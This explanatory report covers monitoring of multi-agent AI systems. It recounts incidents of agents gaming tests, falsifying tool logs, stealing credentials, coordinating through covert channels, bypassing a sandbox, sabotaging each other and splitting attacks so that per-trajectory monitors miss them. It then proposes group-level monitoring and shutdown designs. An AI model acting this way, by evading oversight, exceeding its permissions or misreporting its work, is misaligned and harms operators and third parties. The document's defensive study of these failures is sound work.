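OpenAI erased the messages on the original message board when it rebuilt the package service on July 6. Anderson also writes that OpenAI did this without detecting the board, but responders had identified it nine days earlier. OpenAI says, however, that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not appreciate the board's existence or the significance of the communication.

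Erasing the messages also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident, an internal research model, while agents could use the earlier board. Two days after the rebuild, agents running on this model found another way to communicate through the same service. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate could have hidden this increase.

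After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It is also tightening network isolation, adding sensors and traps for intruders, and building a way to halt a whole class of evaluations at once. Its planned rules for escalating alerts include unauthorised coordination across agents or runs as a trigger. OpenAI also says it will clarify who may stop a run, the change that most directly addresses the June 27 failure.

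### Records that agents can change

A monitor that checks an agent's claims against its log works only if the log is accurate. METR found that the agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. The cases it found were all small tests that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, and METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to fool people. The steps that set up the false results remained visible, so a reader could still see where the log stopped being trustworthy.

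OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, but OpenAI was discussing the models' behavior in training, so the two may refer to different records. METR also warns that more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect, and that it can't rule out having missed some.

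In the separate activity of July 19, agents obtained 956 secrets from an OpenAI system, including credentials for the sensors of its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these to interfere with monitoring. But if the same stolen credentials give access to both an agent's log and a network sensor, the two are not independent safeguards for an operator who relies on them.

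METR's investigation also shows how hard it is to review a large group of agents after the fact. The team had six days on site and used about $400,000 of free API credits for analysis. It relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewing agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

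In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the reviewing agent did not clearly say this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first reviewer had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR did not find that either reviewer had lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if one had. A live monitor that treats the group's approval as permission would make the same mistake, and there would be less time for anyone to correct it.

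OpenAI also set the dates, could remove non-public information, and excluded from the scope the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish to encourage other companies to invite investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Its findings are therefore strong evidence of what the agents wrote and did, but not an independent judgement of OpenAI's monitoring.

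### The 3,700 names on a German wiki

In September 2026, news reports described a second, larger group of OpenAI agents. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 names they had given themselves posted 18,000 messages to DSEwiki, a public German site, over six weeks. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were probably taking part in internal tests.

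The figure of 3,700 counts names rather than agents, and an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. METR's figure of 1,200 is firmer because METR could match transcripts to messages, while the researchers who studied the wiki had only public posts. Even with transcripts, METR at first mistook a leading agent's name for the name of a phase in one of the group's projects.

What OpenAI knew is less clear than in the Hugging Face case. Reuters reports that outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents. The posts had begun about three months earlier, in May. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* adds that, according to the researchers, OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the agents started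 posting. If so, somebody at the company may have noticed long before the public did. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the incident, and told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report.

Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. These discoveries establish that OpenAI's public account was incomplete. They don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because outsiders can search a public site's edit history but can't learn from it how many agents did nothing wrong or how many left no trace.

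OpenAI also reportedly did not learn until August that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal in June. This delay of at least a month was several times longer than in the Hugging Face case, where a public alert from the victim helped OpenAI make the connection.

### Coordination across separate test runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem while assessing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson recounts that the model tried to carry out a real software supply-chain attack by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project. Agents in different evaluation runs also coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that agents in other runs had created.

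The institute reportedly counted 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). The reuse of accounts across runs matters more for monitoring than the rate does. A reviewer who sees an agent log in to an account can't tell, without the record of the earlier run, that another agent created the account without permission. The count is also harder to interpret when runs exchange information, because ten affected runs might reflect ten separate decisions to break the rules or one decision that other agents copied.

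### Harm divided among agents

Unlike in the other cases, people directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to break its operation into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic had safeguards on this traffic, but according to Anderson, its monitoring failed when the attackers divided the work this way. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, then spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

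This is the clearest evidence among these incidents that reading every trajectory can be inadequate if a monitor reads them one at a time. If one agent looks for weak points in a network and another tests passwords, each may appear to be doing legitimate security work. The evidence of an attack is the combination of tasks, their common target and the person who assigned them. An operator who lowered the alert threshold for individual trajectories would also flag many real security professionals.

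In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, a monitor reading a single agent's trajectory, with no information about the group, could have raised an alarm. Individual agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking another company, but OpenAI had no model reading those trajectories at the time. When OpenAI later ran auto-review on a set of them, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Such a monitor would not have revealed that hundreds of agents were working together.

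### Tests that reach real systems

Except for the espionage campaign and possibly the Medicare access, these incidents began in tests. Mistakes in a simulation do little damage only while the agent's actions stay inside it. The customer-service simulation in *Screen Before You Serve* used synthetic tool responses, but OpenAI's test gave its agents a real package service that was shared by many runs and connected to other systems. The boundary between that test and the outside world was software that the agents could attack.

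A test of this kind needs its own live monitor. It may need closer monitoring than ordinary use, because testers choose difficult tasks, allow long runs and remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off classifiers that would have refused the tasks, since they would have spoiled the measurement. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the trajectory and alerts someone. If that person stops an agent because it has left the test environment, little is lost, since the agent is no longer doing the task the test was meant to measure.

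Such a monitor would have to distinguish an assigned attack from an unauthorised one. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. That is weak evidence that they would have helped here, because the task in ExploitGym is to attack software, and a classifier that flags every attempt to exploit software would also flag agents that kept to their assigned task. The useful signal was the target, because an agent told to attack a particular program is no longer doing its task when it uses someone else's credentials on Hugging Face.

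The same unusual conditions make the number of agents involved a poor guide to deployed behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a publicly available model running with reduced safeguards, so the problem was not confined to a research prototype. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that its standard product instructions and software could reduce this more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, and even a hundredfold reduction leaves many cases if the traffic is large enough.

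### What commentators infer about groups

Anderson argues that misbehaviour can spread from one agent to another, so that many fail together. The Hugging Face transcripts are consistent with this. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board quickly joined the attack. However, agents mostly found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade, as Anderson acknowledges. To measure the effect of the group, a researcher would have to show the same messages to randomly chosen agents and compare their behaviour with that of agents that saw none.

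It is also uncertain how much working as a group added to the agents' abilities. METR believes they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent working alone probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But METR did not run a lone agent for comparison, and it notes that the coordination may also have distracted the agents. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents using the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where working in parallel leaves defenders less time to respond.

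Anderson's most speculative claim is that groups of rogue agents will tend to adopt more ambitious goals than their members had. He argues that an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help, and that groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be more persistent and harder to detect. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents' methods became more ambitious, from asking for hints to attacking a company, but their goal was still to pass the test.

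## Designing monitoring for groups of agents

Suppose a shop lets its customer-service agents approve refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone. One day, 40 agents each approve three $90 refunds to the same account. Every refund is under the limit and every trajectory passes review, but the account receives

$$40 \times 3 \times \$90 = \$10{,}800.$$

Reading each trajectory more carefully would not have helped much, because none of the 40 contains a violation. Halving the limit to $50 would block many honest refunds and still allow 120 payments of $45, totaling $5,400. The evidence is the account's total, which does not appear in any one agent's record.

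*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, simulated a very similar case. Five service agents dealt with successive contacts from one customer. Each had its own approval limit, and all of them were supposed to respect a shared cap on what the customer received. Their combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten models tested. The agents could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they paid out more and checked the history less often.

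### The design, in order

The operator first needs a register of her agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting ID, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. Recording only the model or the job would not distinguish the 40 refund agents, which may be identical copies. If they also share a login, the payment log will show 120 refunds by one user. The register should also record which agent started which, since an agent's helpers can keep running after someone shuts that agent down. A time limit on each helper would eventually stop any that are left running.

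The log also has to cover the software around the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined a collection of failed runs called Who&When. In 45% of its hand-crafted failures, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. An investigator who looked only for the responsible agent would blame an agent that had not written the answer.

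The next step is to list the channels, meaning anything that one agent can change and another can read. These include messages, shared files, memory, code, job queues and published prices. A list limited to chat tools would have missed the package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. An operator could look for channels by searching access logs for places where one agent writes and another later reads.

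Reid and colleagues describe how a shared file misled agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to notice.

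The third step is to link trajectories by task and by the resource they affect. If the 40 refund trajectories belong to 40 separate tasks, only the account connects them. If the customer had opened 40 accounts, the operator would have to link the refunds by the bank account that received the money. Each type of link reveals some harms that are spread across trajectories and misses others, so the operator should choose links based on what harm someone could do in small steps.

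People who divide an attack into parts may leave no common label linking them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) therefore compares each new request with earlier requests of similar meaning, including some from other user accounts. In rare cases, the system sends the suspicious transcripts together to a second monitor, which judges whether they form one attack. In tests with 50 attack tasks hidden in harmless traffic, the system caught more misuse than a standard monitor, and did so earlier. However, the harmless traffic was only 10 or 100 times as large as the attack traffic, so attacks were far more common than most operators should expect. The paper concludes that the method helps with distributed misuse but "does not solve" it.

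With the links in place, the operator can compute population metrics and should start with simple totals. For example, an alert when any account receives more than $500 in a day would have gone off at the sixth refund.

Finally, she must decide who may stop one agent, a group or a channel, and what happens if that person does not answer. Wang and colleagues found that something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs they studied, but no response removed it. OpenAI had a similar problem on June 27, when staff identified the message board and let the run continue.

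What to stop depends on the cause. In the refund case, blocking payments to the account would limit the loss and let all 40 agents keep serving other customers. If the agents had acted on a false note in a shared file, someone would need to withdraw the file. Stopping the whole group makes sense if the agents are faulty, or if nobody can find the cause quickly.

Stopping an agent does not undo its influence on the others. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one member of a simulated hiring panel biased instructions for two rounds and then removed the instructions. The bias had already spread to the other agents, and it persisted. An operator who stops a faulty agent should also check what it wrote to shared files and which agents read it.

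Sometimes the best response is to change the workflow. After Ma and colleagues used other agents to diagnose and repair the compensation process, payments stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. However, the new runs used only one model, and by the $3/n$ rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%.

### When many agents fail at once

If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, the operator should expect about 10 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 3.1, and 30 or more failures would occur on about one day in 5 million. Thirty failures in one day are therefore strong evidence of a common cause.

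Even a weak connection between agents makes bad days much more frequent. If $n$ agents each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the daily count is

$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the average is still 10 but the standard deviation rises to 10.4. Under the beta-binomial, one standard model of such correlation, 30 or more failures would occur on about one day in 17. An operator would hardly notice a correlation of 0.01 by comparing two agents, and would not detect it by tracking only the monthly average.

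The count does not identify the cause, which could be a model update, a broken tool, a misleading file or an unusual batch of customer requests. The operator can look for something the failing agents share more often than the rest. If a fifth of all agents use a certain tool, about 6 of 30 failing agents would use it by chance. If 27 do, she should examine the tool first.

Anderson distinguishes between failures that spread from one agent to another and failures that a shared environment triggers in many agents. Timing may help tell them apart. Failures that spread should follow the channels on the operator's list, and each agent should fail after reading something from an agent that failed earlier. A bad update to a shared tool can affect agents within minutes, even if they have never exchanged anything.

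### Anthropic's experiments with groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of agents making the same choice at the same time. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository. In another, researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

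Identical branch names are a nuisance, but the same habit can exhaust a shared resource. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with 30 requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had only 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. A reviewer reading one trajectory might see only an impatient agent and miss that the system had almost stopped working, which is clear from the totals.

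The pricing experiment shows why the list of channels must include more than messages. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Reading their messages would have revealed the agreement on minimum prices but not the price matching through the board.

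Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had told the independent agents to search only certain directories. About half of the group's findings were outside those directories, and within them the two methods seemed comparable. Only 12 findings were common to both, so a test of independent agents would have been a poor guide to which flaws the group would find.

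In a longer experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. The researchers measured how many proposed code changes the agents merged into the main version, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. With 80 agents, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared code. An operator who tracked only the merge rate would have mistaken agents working separately for agents working together. Neither measure covered the quality of the games, which were all bad.

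The most serious failures came from conflicting instructions. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. With every model, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work and access, sometimes disguising who was responsible. The agent IDs in a log should therefore come from the login system, not from the name an agent gives itself. A register that grouped tasks by the resource they affected could have revealed the conflict before the sabotage began, because it would have shown three incompatible jobs on one program.

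Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But a truce was not always a success, because in several Mythos 5 runs the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up on the task their users had set. A monitor that counted only unresolved conflicts would have recorded these runs as satisfactory.

All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, often with identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents elsewhere to have more varied backgrounds and models. The results are more relevant to a company that runs hundreds of copies of one agent, as in the refund example.

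### From simulation metrics to live signals

Ganesh and colleagues define three population metrics for how agents influence one another's judgement when a panel of them scores something over several rounds. Conformity means the variance of their scores falls from one round to the next. Polarization means the average score moves towards an end of the scale, and inertia means the average changes less with each round. In simulated code review, hiring and peer review, the variance typically fell to half its starting value or less.

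All three trends could also appear in a panel that was settling on the correct answer. In the coding experiments, discussion cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%, but some types of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers rated fit to use. An operator therefore needs to track outcomes by type as well as the reviewers' scores.

The table matches simulation metrics, including some from SWARM and Emergence World, to signals an operator could collect:

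| Simulation metric | Live signal | What it would detect | Data needed | Action | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of a shared cap | Total paid to each account by all agents | Harm divided into permitted pieces | Payment ledger with agent IDs | Block payments to the account | Payments to accounts nobody has linked |
| Toxicity rate | Share of accepted deals that audits find harmful | A broad fall in quality | Random audits | Require approval for the affected type of deal | Rare, severe failures |
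| Quality gap | Audited outcomes of accepted deals compared with offers accepted at random after rejection | Agents choosing worse offers | Outcomes for some rejected offers | Restore the previous acceptance rule | Outcomes of offers too risky to accept |
| Confirmed deceptions | Agents' claims that contradict the records | False claims passed between agents | Messages and independent logs | Correct the claim for every recipient | Lies about things no log records |
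| Conformity | Fall in the variance of reviewers' scores after discussion | Reviewers copying one another | Each reviewer's score in every round | Have a person judge the evidence | Whether the shared answer is right |
| Requests per accepted job | The same ratio in a live queue | Agents flooding a shared resource | Request log by agent and time | Limit requests in that channel | Whether the underlying jobs are legitimate |
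| Merge rate and code sharing | The same measures in a live repository | Conflicting work, or agents avoiding one another | Repository history | Divide the work differently | Whether the product is any good |
| Agents failing on the same day | Daily failures, grouped by what the agents share | A common cause | Failure reports, model versions, tools and files | Pause the shared tool, file or version | Failures nobody reports |

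These uses are proposals, because the metrics come mainly from simulated groups and the studies behind them did not test them as alarms on live traffic. Some signals, such as the total per account, need little validation because they measure the harm directly. Others, such as conformity, need to be compared with real outcomes before they trigger automatic action.

### Removing one signal at a time

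A simulation can help the operator decide which data to collect. She records simulated runs with known failures, gives them to the monitor, then repeats the test with one signal missing. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Signal removed | Divided refunds caught, of 50 | False records caught, of 50 | Request floods caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 41 | 50 |
| Account totals | 2 | 41 | 50 |
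| Origin of shared files | 48 | 9 | 50 |
| Request counts | 48 | 41 | 6 |
| Text of agents' messages | 47 | 39 | 50 |

The text of the messages adds little here, so she might keep it for a shorter time. But the test covers only three kinds of failure, and the messages could be the only sign of a fourth, such as a private agreement on prices. She should also try removing signals in pairs, because if two carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing.

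Researchers have tested removing signals from monitors for individual agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that removing a measure of the improbability of the model's own words did not change detection in four collections of runs (a difference in AUROC of 0.000). The paper concludes that this type of monitor needs structured tool results but not access to the model's word probabilities.

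A similar comparison by Ma and colleagues shows why catching failures should not be the only measure. Their auditing agent found all 44 planted failures in 100 runs when it had to follow a detailed reporting procedure, and 43 with a simple prompt. But 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that a reader could trace in the log when it followed the procedure, compared with 42 of 87 with the simple prompt. Choosing signals in this way is still a proposal for live groups of agents.

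### Measuring how early a signal moves

A signal's lead time is the time between its first alarm and the harm. Suppose the 120 refunds arrive over four hours, one every two minutes. The $500 alert goes off at the sixth refund, after 12 minutes. If a person takes 30 minutes to block the account, the agents will have approved 21 refunds by then, worth $1,890. An automatic block on any payment that would take the total above $500 would limit the loss to $450. A report that adds up the payments overnight would come too late to prevent any of the loss.

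The operator can run this test in simulation because there she knows when each failure begins and when it does harm. She should report the lead time together with the false alarm rate, since a signal that is always on would have a long lead time. She also needs to count the failures that never moved the signal. The test of distributed attacks scored each missed campaign as though it had been detected at the end of the agent's run. This keeps missed campaigns in the average but makes them look like late detections.

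Some published evidence suggests that early warning is possible. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) studies how to predict a web agent's failures while it is still working, and cites a related system, PrefixGuard, that predicts them from the first part of a trajectory. Such work mostly concerns failure on a single task. It is still largely untested whether metrics such as conformity or code sharing change before a group does harm. Simulated time may also pass at a different rate from live time, so the order in which signals change is likely to transfer better than a lead time in minutes.

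### Rehearsing shutdown

Full shutdown rehearsals for groups of agents are still mostly proposals. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as missing helpers, corrupted results and slow responses, and measuring whether the system contains them or makes them worse. They also suggest slipping known failures into the human reviewers' queue. Comparing how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time would show how many they miss because of the workload.

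For the refund agents, a rehearsal could use a simulated payment system and a false note in a shared file. When the alert arrives, staff try to stop the refunds, and the operator records how long this takes, which agents are still running, and whether the note is still there when the agents restart. She might find that 38 agents stop within a minute, but the other two had started helpers that are missing from the register, and those helpers approve another 11 refunds. She would then know to fix the register before buying a better detector.

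The rehearsal should involve the whole group, because a group may respond differently from its members. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. A successful rehearsal is limited evidence that the agents would stop in deployment, since a model that detects the exercise may stop more readily than it otherwise would.

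### What group monitoring costs

Linking trajectories brings scattered information together. A monitor that groups refunds by customer may also collect that customer's complaints, purchases and addresses. If the monitor is a language model, it might reveal one customer's details while reporting on another. Ma and colleagues found that agents passed restricted information to someone who lacked permission to see it in 70 of 90 runs of another simulated workflow. Reid and colleagues recommend letting agents work with placeholders while separate software holds the real values. A monitor could use the same method, adding up refunds to "account 17" without access to the customer's identity.

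If a model compares every trajectory with every other, the computation required grows quickly with the number of trajectories. A thousand trajectories form 499,500 pairs. Linking trajectories by account avoids most of this work, because an ordinary database can do the grouping and adding, and a model needs to read only groups that look suspicious. A map of which agents, tools and files are connected can also reduce how much the model reads. Giving such a map to Ma and colleagues' auditing agent cut its input tokens by 21.9%, and it still found all 44 planted failures.

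A false alarm does more damage when it stops a whole group. A group of 1,000 independent agents that averages 10 failures a day would reach 20 by chance about once in ten months. If failures had a correlation of 0.01 between agents, this would happen about one day in seven. Alarms in the correlated case may have a real common cause, but often one too minor to justify stopping 1,000 agents. It makes sense to investigate at 20 failures, pause a suspect tool at 30, and stop the group only for severe harm or a failure that keeps spreading. SWARM's circuit breaker also did worse at its strictest setting.

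Poor calibration can cause false shutdowns too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a drift monitor on 17 simulated agents. With a well-matched threshold, it flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had changed and none of the ten healthy ones. With a poorly matched threshold, it also gave warnings for three healthy agents. The changed agents exceeded the better threshold by a factor of at least 3.3, so the test gives little evidence about milder drift. Audits of groups can also create a lot of extra work. The auditing agent that found all 44 planted failures also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. Some of those reports may have been correct, but someone would have to check them.

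Monitors can share weaknesses with the agents they watch, as well as with each other. Anderson argues that a monitor should always use a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family. This probably reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, groups that mixed models from different families still amplified particular security flaws and spread the hiring bias.

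A different model may also be a worse monitor. With the same auditing procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro each caught all 44 planted failures, Kimi K2.6 caught 41, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning caught 18. The operator should measure each candidate's recall before choosing one for its independence.

Letting several monitors discuss a case and vote may not solve the problem either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This suggests giving one monitor the linked evidence instead of dividing it among several. A database query can check a rule that is simple enough to write down, such as a limit on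 refunds per account, without relying on a model's judgement.

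## Keeping the monitor and the simulation valid after release

An alert at $500 of refunds per account per day may suit the shop's current customers. If the shop starts selling to hotels, a single legitimate return could exceed that amount, and the number of alerts would rise even though the agents hadn't changed. A base rate, a recall or a threshold holds only for the agents, tools, users and monitor it was based on. When one of these changes, the operator needs to know which estimates to redo.

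### What to measure again

| Change | Estimates that may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Failure rates in every situation, the forecast base rate, the monitor's recall, the alert threshold | Replay recent traffic and seed failures typical of the new model |
| New tool | Failure rates for tasks that use it, recall for harm done through it | Check that the log captures its calls and write scenarios for it |
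| New instructions | Failure rates, and the false positive rate if the agent's permissions changed | Rerun the scenarios and a sample of recent tasks |
| New user group | The mix of situations, the base rate, precision | Audit a random sample of the group's trajectories |
| New grader or monitor | Recall, false positive rate, calibration, every trend | Run it on stored trajectories beside the old one |

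In the earlier formula for the live rate, $r = \sum_i w_i f_i$, a new user group mainly changes the weights $w_i$. The stress-test results for each situation stay usable, so the operator only has to measure how often each situation now arises. A new model changes the failure rates $f_i$, so the operator also has to repeat the stress tests.

A new product can require new measurements even if the model stays the same. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has different tools, instructions and run lengths from one that stops after answering a request.

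Some agents also change between releases because they accumulate memories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends checking that a running agent still has the properties its developer validated before release. The check should not depend on the agent's own reports. The paper also recommends memory checkpoints, which let an operator return an agent to an earlier state. The operator could also use these checkpoints to measure how memories have changed the agent, by running the same scenarios on a fresh copy and on one with six months of memories.

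An operator who finds a gap in her monitoring should also revise her past counts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. If an operator had reported no cases in 10 million trajectories, but can show that the monitor read only 6 million of them, the $3/n$ limit rises from 3 to 5 in 10 million and applies only to the traffic the monitor read.

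Anthropic has required re-measurement of its training environments. In April 2026 it froze all changes to them for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

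### Turning an incident into a scenario

OpenAI evaluated its long-running model by having it enter the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

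OpenAI found that improving performance on evaluations it built from failures like this one led to safer behaviour in real use. It has not published a detailed procedure for building these evaluations, but this case can illustrate a possible procedure.

First, the operator saves the starting state: the files, both sets of instructions, the tools, the permissions, and the versions of the model, harness and monitor. She needs a copy from before the first bad step, because the live environment soon changes. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record entries, so a model that entered the contest today would face a different task.

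Next, she removes personal data and working credentials. She must use the same substitute for each real name or account throughout, or the scenario may lose the connection that made the incident possible. The substitutes should look ordinary, since the model could recognize from obvious placeholders that it is in a test. They must also not belong to anyone. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, which made it harder for the model to tell what was part of the exercise.

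She then varies the circumstances. In the NanoGPT case, she could reverse the order of the two instructions, replace GitHub with email, or make the restriction impossible to bypass. Some versions should be harmless because the agent has permission to publish, so that a monitor can't score well by flagging every pull request. Others should have no permitted solution. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that the model cannot solve within its assigned scope.

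Finally, she holds some cases back. Suppose 12 incidents have produced 10 variants each. She might use four incidents to train the agent, four to tune the monitor, and four only for the final test. She should divide the incidents rather than the 120 variants, because variants of one incident share wording and structure, and a monitor tuned on nine of them will probably recognise the tenth. Once anyone uses the final four to make improvements, they are no longer an independent test, and she needs new ones. The agent and the monitor should have separate sets because, as Casper and Mindermann warn, using a monitor's output to train a system can make the monitor less reliable.

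OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI had drawn on the incident in its safety work for Astra, so the result is better evidence about this shortcut than about unfamiliar ones. Astra's high evaluation awareness is another reason to interpret the result cautiously.

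A scenario in which the agent never misbehaves can't measure a monitor's recall, because there is no misconduct to catch. One remedy is to run the scenario with a model known to misbehave. Anthropic trained such a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, while the publicly available models Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree. A monitor that misses this model's attacks is clearly inadequate, but it may still miss subtler misconduct even if it catches them.

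### Running two monitors side by side

Suppose an operator replaces her agent's model and her monitor in the same week. Flags fall from 100 per million runs to 60, and she reports a 40% improvement. She then runs each monitor on stored trajectories from each model (invented figures):

| Flags per million runs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 100 | 150 |
| New monitor | 40 | 60 |

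Both monitors flag the new model 50% more often than the old one. The reported fall came entirely from the new monitor, which flags 60% fewer runs than the old monitor for either model. The 100 and the 60 alone would not have been enough to separate the two effects. If the new monitor had flagged fewer of the old model's runs but more of the new model's, no single factor could have converted the old monitor's figures to the new monitor's.

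The operator can easily get the missing figures if she keeps the old monitor and a random sample of old trajectories, because a monitor can read stored records at any time. If she can't keep both, she should change the model and the monitor at different times. OpenAI did something similar when it revised some of its alignment evaluations on September 22. It published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix to the system card, so readers can see how far the scores moved when only the test changed. Comparing Astra with Sol on the new versions would require running Sol on them too.

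Fewer flags could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cases. To find out which, the operator can run both monitors on the same live traffic for a few weeks while only the old one sends alerts. Reviewers then read every flagged run without knowing which monitor flagged it. For the million runs of the new model, they might find:

| Flagged by | Runs | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 50 | 30 |
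| Old monitor only | 100 | 5 |
| New monitor only | 10 | 4 |

Switching would cut false alarms from 115 to 26 and reduce the true cases found from 35 to 34. Before switching, the operator should read the five cases that only the old monitor caught. If all five are deleted databases, she should keep the old monitor for that kind of harm. She also still needs seeded failures, because the comparison can't reveal cases that both monitors missed.

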